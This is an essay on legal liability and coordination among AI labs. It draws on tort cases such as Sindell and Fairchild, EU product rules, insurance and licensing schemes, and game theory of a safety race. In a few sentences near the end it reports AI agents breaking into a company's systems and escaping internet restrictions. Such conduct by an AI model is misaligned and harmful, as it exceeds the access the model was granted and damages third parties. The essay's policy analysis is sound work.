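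In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with two other men. A bird flew up between them, both of the others fired in his direction from 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. It had certainly come from one of their two guns, but nobody could tell which. Under the ordinary rule, Summers would have had to show that a particular man had more likely than not fired the pellet. The chance was only about half for each man, so he would have lost against both.

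In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held two hunters each liable for all of the damage because neither could prove that he had not fired the pellet that hit Summers. The court put the burden of proof on the hunters because both had been careless, and their carelessness had left Summers in the unfair position of having to show which of them had shot him. Shifting the burden was also easier to justify because everyone who could have fired the shot was a defendant.

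Judith Sindell could not meet that condition. She blamed her tumour on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula, and a generation later nobody could say which had made her mother's pills. Sindell sued eleven of them, but making them prove that they had not made the pills would have been harsh, since the company responsible might well not have been among them.

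In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California adopted market-share liability. A claimant has to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, in this case DES. Any of them can avoid liability by proving that it couldn't have made the pills in question, as one company did by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. Each of the others pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market.

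The court expected each company to end up paying for roughly the damage its own pills had done. If 1,000 women each win $1 million, a company with a tenth of the market pays each of them $100,000, or $100 million in total. That is what it would owe if it fully compensated only the 100 women it probably injured.

Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the claimant's injury. He was right about any single case, but the majority's defence works because there were many cases, over which the errors roughly cancel out. Market-share liability therefore suits injuries that many people suffer, and is much harder to justify for a catastrophe that happens once.

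### Paying for a share of the risk

British judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. A man might have breathed in asbestos at four shipyards and fallen ill decades later. One fibre may be enough to start the disease, and doctors cannot tell which shipyard it came from.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed workers with mesothelioma to sue any employer who had wrongfully exposed them to asbestos. The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) sets out the conditions that Lord Bingham, one of the *Fairchild* judges, attached to this. At least two employers must have had a duty to protect the worker from asbestos dust and breached it, the worker must have mesothelioma, any cause other than asbestos at work must be effectively ruled out, and science must be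 unable to show whose asbestos caused the disease.

Lord Bingham admitted that this could be unjust to an employer that had not caused the disease, but he thought it much more unjust to leave the victim with nothing. Without such liability, he pointed out, an employer could have escaped all mesothelioma claims by hiring only people someone else had already exposed. A lab that joins a dangerous race late would benefit from the same loophole.

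*Fairchild* did not settle how much each employer owed. The House of Lords took up that question in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Lord Hoffmann compared the share of the risk each employer had created to a person's chance of winning a raffle, which grows with the number of tickets they buy. The employers were liable only because they *might* have caused the harm, so he thought it fairer to make each pay for its share of the risk. He thought a party that had in fact caused a harm couldn't complain about paying for all of it just because others had caused it too. According to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*, four of the five judges agreed that each employer should pay only for its share.

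The result was hard on victims whose employers had gone out of business. One of the men in the case had worked for four firms. Two of the firms, which accounted for 83.22% of his period of exposure, were insolvent, as were their insurers. His family could therefore collect less than 17% of the damages.

Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma the same year, and each employer is again liable for the full damages. The UK Supreme Court later applied the new law to a company that had increased a woman's asbestos exposure by only 18% over what she breathed in from the general environment. The company had to pay all the damages, though it would have owed only about 15% if they had been divided by share of the risk.

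These exceptions are narrow. In an earlier case, doctors negligently gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and he went blind. But he also had four other conditions that can cause blindness in premature babies, and his claim failed because no evidence showed that the oxygen was responsible. Lord Hoffmann concluded in *Barker* that the *Fairchild* exception applies only if the other possible cause worked in the same way as the defendant's. Someone who worked with asbestos, smoked and developed lung cancer can't use the exception.

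### When one of the firms is bankrupt

The British cases show how much depends on whether liability is joint and several or proportional. Suppose firms A, B and C wrongfully contribute to a harm of 100 million, and their shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole 100 million from any one firm, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Under proportional liability, the victims can collect only 40 million from A, 35 million from B and 25 million from C.

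If all three can pay, each ends up bearing the same amount under either rule. If firm A is bankrupt and uninsured, the results are very different:

| | Joint and several liability | Proportional liability |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A (40%) | 0 | 0 |
| Firm B (35%) | 58.3 million | 35 million |
| Firm C (25%) | 41.7 million | 25 million |
| Victims receive | 100 million | 60 million |

In the middle column, B and C are assumed to divide A's 40 million in proportion to their own shares. If B went bankrupt too, C would owe the full 100 million even though it caused only a quarter of the harm.

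If one contributor goes bankrupt and cannot pay its share of the damages, the other contributors must cover it under joint and several liability, while the victims bear the loss under proportional liability. The other contributors can often do more than the victims to reduce this risk. A rich lab that may have to pay for a start-up's mistakes has a reason to check whether the start-up is insured before selling it access to a model. The lab may also refuse to deal with small firms at all, which would be bad for competition and not obviously good for safety.

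### The farmer below the lake

Lawsuits over climate change are the closest test so far of whether a company must pay its share of a harm to which thousands of others contributed. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose house stands below a glacial lake, sued the German electricity company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped to melt the glaciers and so increased the danger of a flood.

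According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, Lliuya put RWE's share of greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution at 0.38% and wanted the company to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his property. This came to about €17,000, which implies a total cost of about €4.5 million.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against him in May 2025, after ten years of litigation that included a visit by the judges to Peru. But it accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable for damage on the other side of the world, and it rejected several of RWE's defences.

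The court rejected RWE's argument that 0.38% was too small to matter, because a contribution has to be compared with the other contributions, not with the total. RWE's was large by that comparison, and one study ranks the company 42nd among the world's largest corporate emitters. RWE also couldn't plead ignorance, because a company of its size has to keep up with the science, and the effect of burning coal on glaciers had been recognisable since the mid-1960s. Its power stations were legal and had permits, but that was no defence. Liability under the property law that Lliuya relied on depends on the harm, and a German permit doesn't oblige a man in Peru to put up with a threat to his house. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* adds that this kind of liability doesn't require fault.

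Lliuya lost because the court considered the flood risk to his house too low to support a claim. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching the property within 30 years at 1%. He argued that they should multiply this figure by two to four because warming was making the mountainside less stable. The court disagreed, and said that even then the risk would be below 5%, which was still too low.

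The court therefore never had to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the melting, as Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) points out. Lliuya established that such a claim is possible, but not that anyone can prove one.

Much of the court's reasoning would make it harder for an AI lab to avoid liability. One of five leading labs would account for a much larger share of the total than RWE does, and it would struggle to persuade this court that it had no duty to read the research on AI risk. A hospital that automates its waiting list would have a better defence, since its contribution is no larger than those of millions of others.

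The threshold for danger would favour the lab, though. In the five-lab example, each lab runs a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. If a court considered anything under 5% too remote, it might dismiss a claim brought against one lab before the event, even though 2% is an enormous risk when a million lives are at stake. The court might or might not take the five labs' joint risk of 9.6% more seriously. A court can reasonably tell a homeowner who wants help with flood defences to wait until the danger is clearer, but people who face a catastrophe may have no later chance to sue.

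### Several states and one harm

Two months after the Hamm judgment, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for legal questions between states, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Such opinions aren't binding, but governments and other courts take them seriously.

The court said that a state commits a legal wrong by breaching an obligation, such as the duty to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the environment, and not simply by emitting greenhouse gases. A state can breach that duty by failing to regulate private companies. An injured state can hold each wrongdoing state responsible separately, however many contributed, and scientists can work out how much each has emitted. To get compensation, the injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful conduct and its own losses. The court said this is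 harder to show than for local pollution, but not impossible.

If a similar duty applies to dangerous AI, a government that lets its labs take large risks can't defend itself by pointing to other governments that do the same. But climate law has treaties that spell out what states must do, and an agreed unit for measuring each state's contribution, since a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it. AI risk has no equivalent unit. Two labs that use the same amount of computing power may create very different dangers, and a claimant would have to prove the difference before a court could apportion liability.

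### An injury that someone can trace

Existing law handles harm from AI best when everyone knows which system caused it. Suppose a hospital's AI system tells a woman with chest pain that she can go home, and she dies. A software company built the system on a lab's model and sold it to the hospital. Several parties were involved, but all of them can be identified.

In the European Union, her family may be able to sue under Directive 2024/2853, a new law on defective products that covers those marketed after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her death, but not that anyone was careless. They can claim against the software company, and also against the lab if its model was a defective component that made the whole product defective. If both are liable, their liability is joint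 and several, which means the family can recover the full damages from either.

The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely. The company may then try to prove the opposite.

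A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could become important for AI, because developers openly say they don't fully understand their models. Courts will have to decide whether a company that knew its model would have faults, without knowing which, can claim that nobody could have discovered them.

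The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not compensate a job applicant for being rejected by a faulty system. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped her by allowing courts to presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did, though she would still have had to prove the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so she has to rely on national law and the rules against discrimination.

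The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it gives individuals no right to sue over a breach. It relies on regulators, who can fine companies or take products off the market (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Act can still help a claimant indirectly. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, and some of the Act's requirements may well count as such rules.

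The AI Act divides duties among those who supply a general-purpose model, those who supply a system and those who use it. If a software company turns an ordinary chatbot into a medical system that the Act classes as high-risk, it takes on a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, disclose the chatbot's known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the chatbot for high-risk purposes.

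That exception is reasonable for a company that keeps its product out of hospitals, but it would be much less reasonable for one that puts a warning in its terms and then sells the product to hospital suppliers.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a many-hands problem in this arrangement, because the firms that must manage a risk often can't get the information they need from the firms that created it. The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and use tools such as payment services or web browsers. The companies that supply these tools often fall outside the Act's categories, so the Act leaves most of the cooperation to private contracts.

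When labs' models entered outside companies' systems through a test network that turned out to be open to the internet, the victims likewise faced a lab and a contractor that had each relied on the other. Joint and several liability is useful in such cases because the victim doesn't have to work out who misunderstood whom. The lab and the contractor know far more about that and can resolve it between themselves after the victim has been paid.

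### Harm from interchangeable models

Suppose instead that criminals use an AI model to write a program that shuts down a town's water supply. Investigators can tell that a model wrote it, but five labs sell models that could have written it. The town is in much the same position as Judith Sindell, because it can't show which company's product was involved.

The town would still have to show that the labs had done something wrong, such as failing to block obvious requests for help with an attack. A lab would also argue that the criminals, not the lab, caused the damage. If the town succeeded on both points, a court might be tempted to divide the damages among the labs by market share.

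Dividing damages by market share would be a mistake if some AI models are much safer than others. Every DES pill had the same formula, so market share was a good measure of how much harm each company had probably done, but AI models differ in their safeguards. Suppose lab A has 60% of the market and its model helps with one attack per million requests, while lab B has 40% and its model helps with ten. For every million requests across both labs, A's model helps with 0.6 attacks and B's with 4. A is therefore responsible for about 13% of the attacks but would pay 60% of the damages, so it would get almost no benefit from having made its model ten times safer.

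Dividing the damages by share of risk, as in *Barker*, would avoid this, if the court could measure the risks. The labs would probably object that the criminals might have written the program without AI, or copied it from a website. That would make the case more like the blind baby's, where the blindness had several quite different possible causes.

Shifting the burden of proof may work better here than any formula. The drug companies kept no records of who took their pills, and the court in *Sindell* didn't blame them for it. A lab that runs its model on its own computers can record what the model produces, so it can often show that its model did not write the program. If courts held liable every lab that could not clear itself, as they did with the hunters, labs would have a strong reason to keep such records. Keeping them would reduce privacy, and the approach wouldn't work for models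 that people download and run themselves.

### Making everyone else hurry

In the race case, a lab can also add to the danger without its own model injuring anyone. Suppose lab A releases a model early, and lab B skips two months of tests to catch up. B's model then causes an accident that the tests would have prevented. The victims can sue B. Suing A would be much harder, because A's model did not injure them and B's managers decided for themselves to skip the tests.

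Courts have held street racers liable for each other's driving. If one racer hits a pedestrian, the other may have to pay as well, even though his car touched nobody. This doctrine, called concert of action in American law, applies when people pursue a common plan to do something wrongful, or when one person knows that another is breaking a duty and gives him substantial help or encouragement.

A race between labs resembles a street race in some ways, but in *Sindell* the Supreme Court of California rejected the easiest argument for holding all the competitors liable. Sindell argued that the drug companies had acted together because they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court called this "parallel or imitative conduct", found it normal in industry, and said that treating it as a common plan would make almost any manufacturer liable for the products of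 all the others. It distinguished the case of a drag race, where the participants had encouraged one another.

It seems right, as a general rule, that a company isn't liable just for competing with a rival that causes harm. A bakery that opens at five in the morning isn't liable when a rival's exhausted baker starts a fire. If it were, any successful company would have to pay for its competitors' carelessness. A court would probably treat two labs as acting together only if they did something more specific than compete, such as agreeing to drop a safety test.

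A claimant might also try industry-wide liability. In 1972 a federal court in New York considered the claims of 13 children injured by exploding blasting caps. The six defendants made nearly all the blasting caps in the United States. They all left warnings off the individual caps and had delegated some of their safety work to a trade association. The court thought they might have jointly controlled the risk. If so, each would have to prove that it had not made the caps that injured the children.

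The court in *Sindell* refused to extend this theory to 200 drug companies, partly because a government agency closely controlled how they tested and labelled their products. Five AI labs would be closer in number to the six makers of blasting caps, and governments supervise AI labs much less closely than drug companies. But the theory only helps people who can't tell whose product injured them. Lab B's victims already know that B's product injured them, and want to show that lab A is partly to blame for B's haste.

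Industry-wide liability could also discourage labs from cooperating on safety, because setting common standards through a joint body would make them more like the makers of blasting caps. A legislature that adopted this kind of liability for AI would need to protect cooperation that makes products safer.

No existing tort clearly covers a lab's contribution to competitive pressure. A claim over the delegation of decisions to AI would be even harder to win, because people who gradually lose the chance to have a human check decisions about them have usually suffered no injury that tort law recognises.

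### Making small accidents expensive

Even if everyone responsible for a catastrophe could be identified, they might be unable to pay damages, or there might be no functioning court left to award them. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that developers of dangerous AI systems be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. He also proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that a system could have caused a disaster too large to insure.

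Suppose a lab's model has a flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $100 million. The lab could never pay $1 trillion, so the law gives it little reason to care about most of that expected cost. The same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that would cost $20 million. Under ordinary rules, the lab expects to pay $2 million for the small accident, so it wouldn't spend $50 million on fixing the flaw.

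To make the lab take the disaster into account, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $20 million whenever the small accident happens. The lab would then expect to pay 10% of $1.02 billion, or $102 million, which is much more than fixing the flaw would cost.

The idea is clever because the lab would pay while it and the courts still exist. The idea works only if small accidents tend to come before large ones and have the same causes. If the lab can prevent the $20 million accident with a cheap patch that leaves the larger danger in place, it will never pay for that danger. Weil would therefore award higher damages when the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. But this would be hard to judge after a minor accident, and some catastrophes may come without warning.

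Bankruptcy remains a problem. If the lab has only $300 million, it can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay $30 million rather than $102 million and again leaves the flaw alone. Weil would deal with this partly by requiring labs to carry insurance. Large damages also give a lab a strong reason to hide small accidents that other labs could have learned from. Heavier penalties for concealment would help, but they apply only when someone discovers it.

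The proposal would also face constitutional difficulties in American courts. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's loss will rarely be acceptable, and in this example they are fifty times the loss. It has also held that a court may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the case. Weil's damages would be for endangering other people rather than injuring them, but a judge might object to that too.

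The proposal is least clear when several labs share one risk. Suppose five labs use a training method with a hidden flaw, and the expected cost of the resulting disaster is $100 million however many of them use it. If each lab has to pay for the whole risk, they expect to pay $500 million in total. If each pays for the difference it makes, they pay nothing, because the risk would be the same if any one of them stopped using the method. Shapley shares would charge each lab $20 million, which adds up to the right total. But a lab that abandons the method then saves $20 million without making anyone safer, unless the other four abandon it too. And a lab whose haste makes its rivals careless still pays only for accidents with its own models.

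### Insurance, levies and licences

Compulsory insurance is the smallest change to the existing system. Most countries require it of drivers because a careless driver often can't pay for the damage he causes. An insurer would ask a lab how it tests its models and charge careless labs more, if it could identify them. Insurers have decades of records on car crashes but none on AI catastrophes, so the early premiums would be partly guesswork. Insurers also limit what they will pay, so victims would go uncompensated for damage above the limit, and the premium wouldn't reflect that part of the risk.

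The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator of a nuclear power plant must buy private insurance, and if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the large reactors must contribute. The insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give every lab a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which they need when they are racing one another. Labs would want to inspect one another before agreeing to share liability, though they might also use inspections to keep out new competitors. The pool could also go bankrupt if all the labs shared the same flaw.

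A levy charges for risk in advance, so nobody has to wait for an accident or find a solvent defendant. In the five-lab example, one lab adds 18,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, close to the figure American regulators use, it would owe about $180 billion. Hardly any company could pay that, so the levy would amount to a ban. If the lab instead had a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people, it would owe about $10 million, which might barely affect it. A regulator can't set the levy without knowing which of these risks the lab poses.

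A government could instead tax something easier to measure, such as the computing power a lab uses. This would slow all the labs a little and might ease the pressure on each to hurry. But a careful lab would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size, so the tax would need discounts for safety measures that inspectors can verify.

Licensing requires a lab to show that its work is safe enough before it starts. It is the only one of the three that can stop a lab that is willing to pay for the danger it creates, so it is best suited to harms that money can't repair. A regulator could also cap the total risk from all labs and consider the licences it has already granted before issuing a new one. But licensing doesn't compensate anyone, so victims of ordinary accidents would still need liability law.

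It also requires the most from officials. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom worked on enforcing the AI Act. The office paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, while leading AI companies' European offices paid comparable experts between $241,000 and $422,000. An office in this position may grant a licence because it can't find the flaw in the application.

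For that reason, a licence shouldn't automatically protect a lab from being sued. An early version of California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created private bodies to certify AI models and let developers use certification as a defence if a certified model injured someone or damaged property. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Once certified, a developer would have had less reason to fix a danger that the certifier had missed. Under the Hamm court's approach to RWE's permits, which seems better, official approval may be evidence that a company was careful, but it doesn't oblige other people to bear the damage.

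A country can require foreign labs to have insurance or a licence before they sell to its citizens. This gives it some influence over those labs, but much less over models they train and use only internally, and some of the worst accidents may begin with such models.

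## What a lab owes when its rivals do not hold back

No law yet makes the leading AI labs slow down together, so a lab that thinks the race is too fast has to decide what to do while the others keep going. Its managers may feel it is unfair to give up so much because other companies are behaving badly. Moral philosophers have debated a similar complaint in cases of rescue.

### Ten children in a pond

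Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, discuss an example of Peter Singer's. Ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults are standing on the shore. Any one of the adults could rescue all the children, but it would be fair for each to rescue one. Then nine of the adults walk away.

Liam Murphy argued in 2000 that everyone who can help shares the duty to help, and that each person owes only a fair share of what the group owes. According to a review of his book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, morality should not demand more of someone who does her part than it would if everyone did theirs. In the pond case, the last adult may therefore rescue one child and go home. Murphy allowed that special emergencies might be exceptions, but he thought the limit applied to emergencies that keep recurring. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) explains the appeal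 of such a limit by pointing out that if everyone who could rescue people from disease, disaster and poverty did a fair share, nobody's share would be large.

Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska, among others, defend a duty to take up the slack, which means doing more when others do less. The most natural argument for it appears in *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008). If a rescuer shouldn't have to suffer for other people's failings, neither should the children who need rescuing, and they have far more to lose.

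Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that Murphy has to fix each person's share at some moment, and any moment he picks looks arbitrary if the adults arrive at the pond twenty seconds apart. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, the other nine have nothing left to do. So each person's duty already depends on what the others have done. But a person has to help only if the sacrifice is small enough and the need is great.

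### Why Murphy's limit doesn't excuse a racing lab

Murphy's limit concerns duties to help. He contrasts those duties with the duty not to harm, which each person has individually. If four people are pushing children into the pond, a fifth can't excuse pushing one in by saying that he has done no more than his share.

A lab that runs a 2% risk of catastrophe is in the fifth person's position, though it doesn't intend any harm. If all five labs in the earlier example did what they ought to, each would stop running its own risk. Stopping is therefore the lab's fair share, and that share doesn't grow when the other four refuse to do theirs.

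Murphy's limit could protect the lab from further demands. Suppose each of the five labs ought to pay $1 billion towards defences against dangerous AI, and four of them refuse. On both Murphy's view and Stemplowska's, the fifth must still pay something. Murphy would keep its share at $1 billion, while on Stemplowska's view it might owe as much as $5 billion if it can afford this and the defences would save many lives.

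A shared allowance for risk is a harder case. Suppose the public accepts a total risk of 1% and each of five labs is entitled to about 0.2%. If four labs run 2% each, they use up the whole allowance many times over before the fifth does anything. It seems unfair to make the fifth lab give up its 0.2%, but the people in danger have good reason to want this. Even if the fifth lab may keep its share, a lab that runs a 2% risk is taking ten times what it is entitled to.

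A lab can make a better argument from what economists call the theorem of the second best. Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate it with an example borrowed from David Estlund. Pill A cures your pain but causes nausea that is worse than the pain, and pill B prevents the nausea. You should take both, but if the pharmacy runs out of B, you shouldn't take A by itself. Similarly, it may be best for all the labs to stop together but a mistake for one to stop alone. The example shows only that this is possible. Whether it is true of a particular lab depends largely on how its rivals would respond.

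### Two labs and a promise

Suppose there are only two labs, and each can stop or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the labs, with A's payoff first:

| | Lab B stops | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A stops | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. If B races, A again does better by racing, because it gets 2 instead of 1. B is in the same position, so both labs race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had stopped.

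A conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if others do, can change this. Suppose A makes a binding promise to do whatever B does. B can no longer get 5 by racing alone. It gets 4 if it holds back and 2 if it races, so it holds back, and so does A. If B races anyway, A races too and gets 2, the same as it would have got without the promise. A lab therefore can't refuse to make such a promise on the grounds that a reckless rival might take advantage of it.

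The promise has to be binding because once B has stopped, A would prefer to race and get 5. Each lab also has to be able to check what the other is doing. Suppose a lab that secretly races gets 5 if nobody notices, and 2 if its rival finds out in time to race too. If the chance of discovery is p, cheating is worth 5 − 3p on average, which is less than the 4 from keeping the promise whenever p is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss many cases and still deter cheating, but they have to discover it while the rival still has time to respond.

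The situation is easier if racing alone is worth less to a lab than stopping together. Suppose it is worth 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the lab's managers think their own haste could get them killed. Each lab then prefers to do whatever the other does. Once both have stopped, neither has any reason to start again, even without a binding promise, but if both are racing, neither wants to be the only one to stop.

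In this second game, a lab's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks the rival will stop with probability q, its expected payoff is 1 + 3q from stopping and 2 + q from racing, so it should stop if q is more than one half. Even an informal assurance could be enough, because a lab that persuades its rival to stop then does best by stopping too.

The payoffs count only what the labs gain or lose. They can explain why a lab races, but they don't justify endangering anyone else.

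### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early account of this problem when all three were at OpenAI. They argued that competition could make AI companies take more risk than the companies themselves would like. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to payoffs in the first table:

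- Shared upside. The companies gain a lot if they all cooperate, which raises the 4.
- Low exposure. A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't, which raises the 1.
- Low advantage. A company gains little by taking advantage of the others' restraint, which lowers the 5.
- Shared downside. Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates, which lowers the 2.

The fifth factor is high trust, which affects what each company expects the others to do. In the first game, trust alone does not help, because even a lab that is certain its rival will stop does better by racing. Trust helps once the advantage of racing alone has fallen from 5 to 3. People who want labs to cooperate should therefore probably worry about that advantage before trust.

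The advantage of being first may already be smaller than labs assume. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before committing. They suggest correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can lead them to behave that way.

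Their account assumes that the companies would like to take less risk, but Karnofsky thinks too many of them wouldn't. In the game, a lab that dismisses the danger might value racing together at 5 and stopping together at 4, so no promise from A would persuade it to stop. A would neither lose nor gain by making the promise.

### When every lab waits for the others

Critics complain that a conditional promise lets a lab sound responsible while it carries on as before. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls Anthropic's early pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger had called it a pledge that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

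The complaint is fair if the promise requires everyone to join. If a lab has four rivals and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is about 6%, and it falls to zero if any one of them is determined to race.

A lab can avoid this by asking less of its rivals before it slows down. Suppose that, of five labs, A slows down a little unconditionally, B will slow down if one other lab has, C if two have, and D if three have, while E never will. A goes first and B, C and D follow, so four of the five slow down. If A, B, C and D had each insisted on unanimity, E's refusal would have kept all five racing.

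Labs can also get stuck over who stops first. If two labs each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises forever without stopping. They need to agree on a date to stop together, or one of them has to stop first.

Rival labs also have to agree on what counts as holding back equally. If every lab froze its work on 1 January, whichever was ahead would stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. A lab that was behind could reasonably reject a freeze on these grounds. It would have less reason to reject a limit on how capable any lab's models may be, because it could still catch up to the limit.

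OpenAI's leaders proposed something like this on 30 November 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, they want to limit how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed people's, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. To reach the next level, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how well it predicts the next piece of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that labs calculate this differently, so their results are hard to compare. Until labs use the same method, outsiders would struggle to check whether a lab that promised to stay below the limit had done so.

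### Promises with a way out

The labs' safety policies are conditional in a less helpful way. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Leads in AI have recently lasted weeks or months, so this exception could apply most of the time. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead, though it publishes reports on its risks and has let METR review part of one.

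The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would do this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

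The requirement to stay safer than the other developer is useful, because two labs with the same rule could not keep undercutting each other on safety. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. As a lab's rivals become more reckless, its own conduct makes less difference to the total risk, so the condition becomes easier to meet as the danger grows. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the condition.

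Under both policies, a lab tells its rivals what it will do if they behave badly, but makes no clear offer of what it will do if they behave well. In the two-lab game, that offer is what makes stopping attractive.

### Pauses after accidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past the restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI again paused training and other work with its most capable models. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

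These pauses were unilateral, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. They are only modest evidence that the companies would sacrifice anything for the public, because a company whose software is breaking into other people's computers has plenty of selfish reasons to switch it off. But two labs stopped important work for weeks in the middle of the race and remained among the leaders, which makes it much harder to claim that competition rules out any pause.

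### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July, senior employees of several leading labs signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The letter didn't commit any company to anything, so outsiders had nothing to check.

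The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan in Amodei's September essay. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate globally. The essay's one commitment was Anthropic's promise to take the first step on its own, since the other two depended on rivals and governments.

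Altman backed the essay and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk also backed it but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Under that approach, each lab would decide for itself when to hold back, and its rivals would get nothing in return for doing the same.

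Altman's decision to match the evaluators first is unsurprising, because they cost little compared with a slowdown. Drawing on his experience at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky told Wiblin that campaigners it funded had persuaded many food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and that perhaps half or more of the promises had been kept. He thinks this worked because the change cost the companies little. He also sees no way to make the risk from AI really low without government policy.

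By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as one, for $1 billion over five years. A rival deciding whether Anthropic is holding back may not want to rely on a firm that could lose a billion-dollar contract, even though companies commonly pay their own auditors.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported on 2 December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

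### A six-week delay

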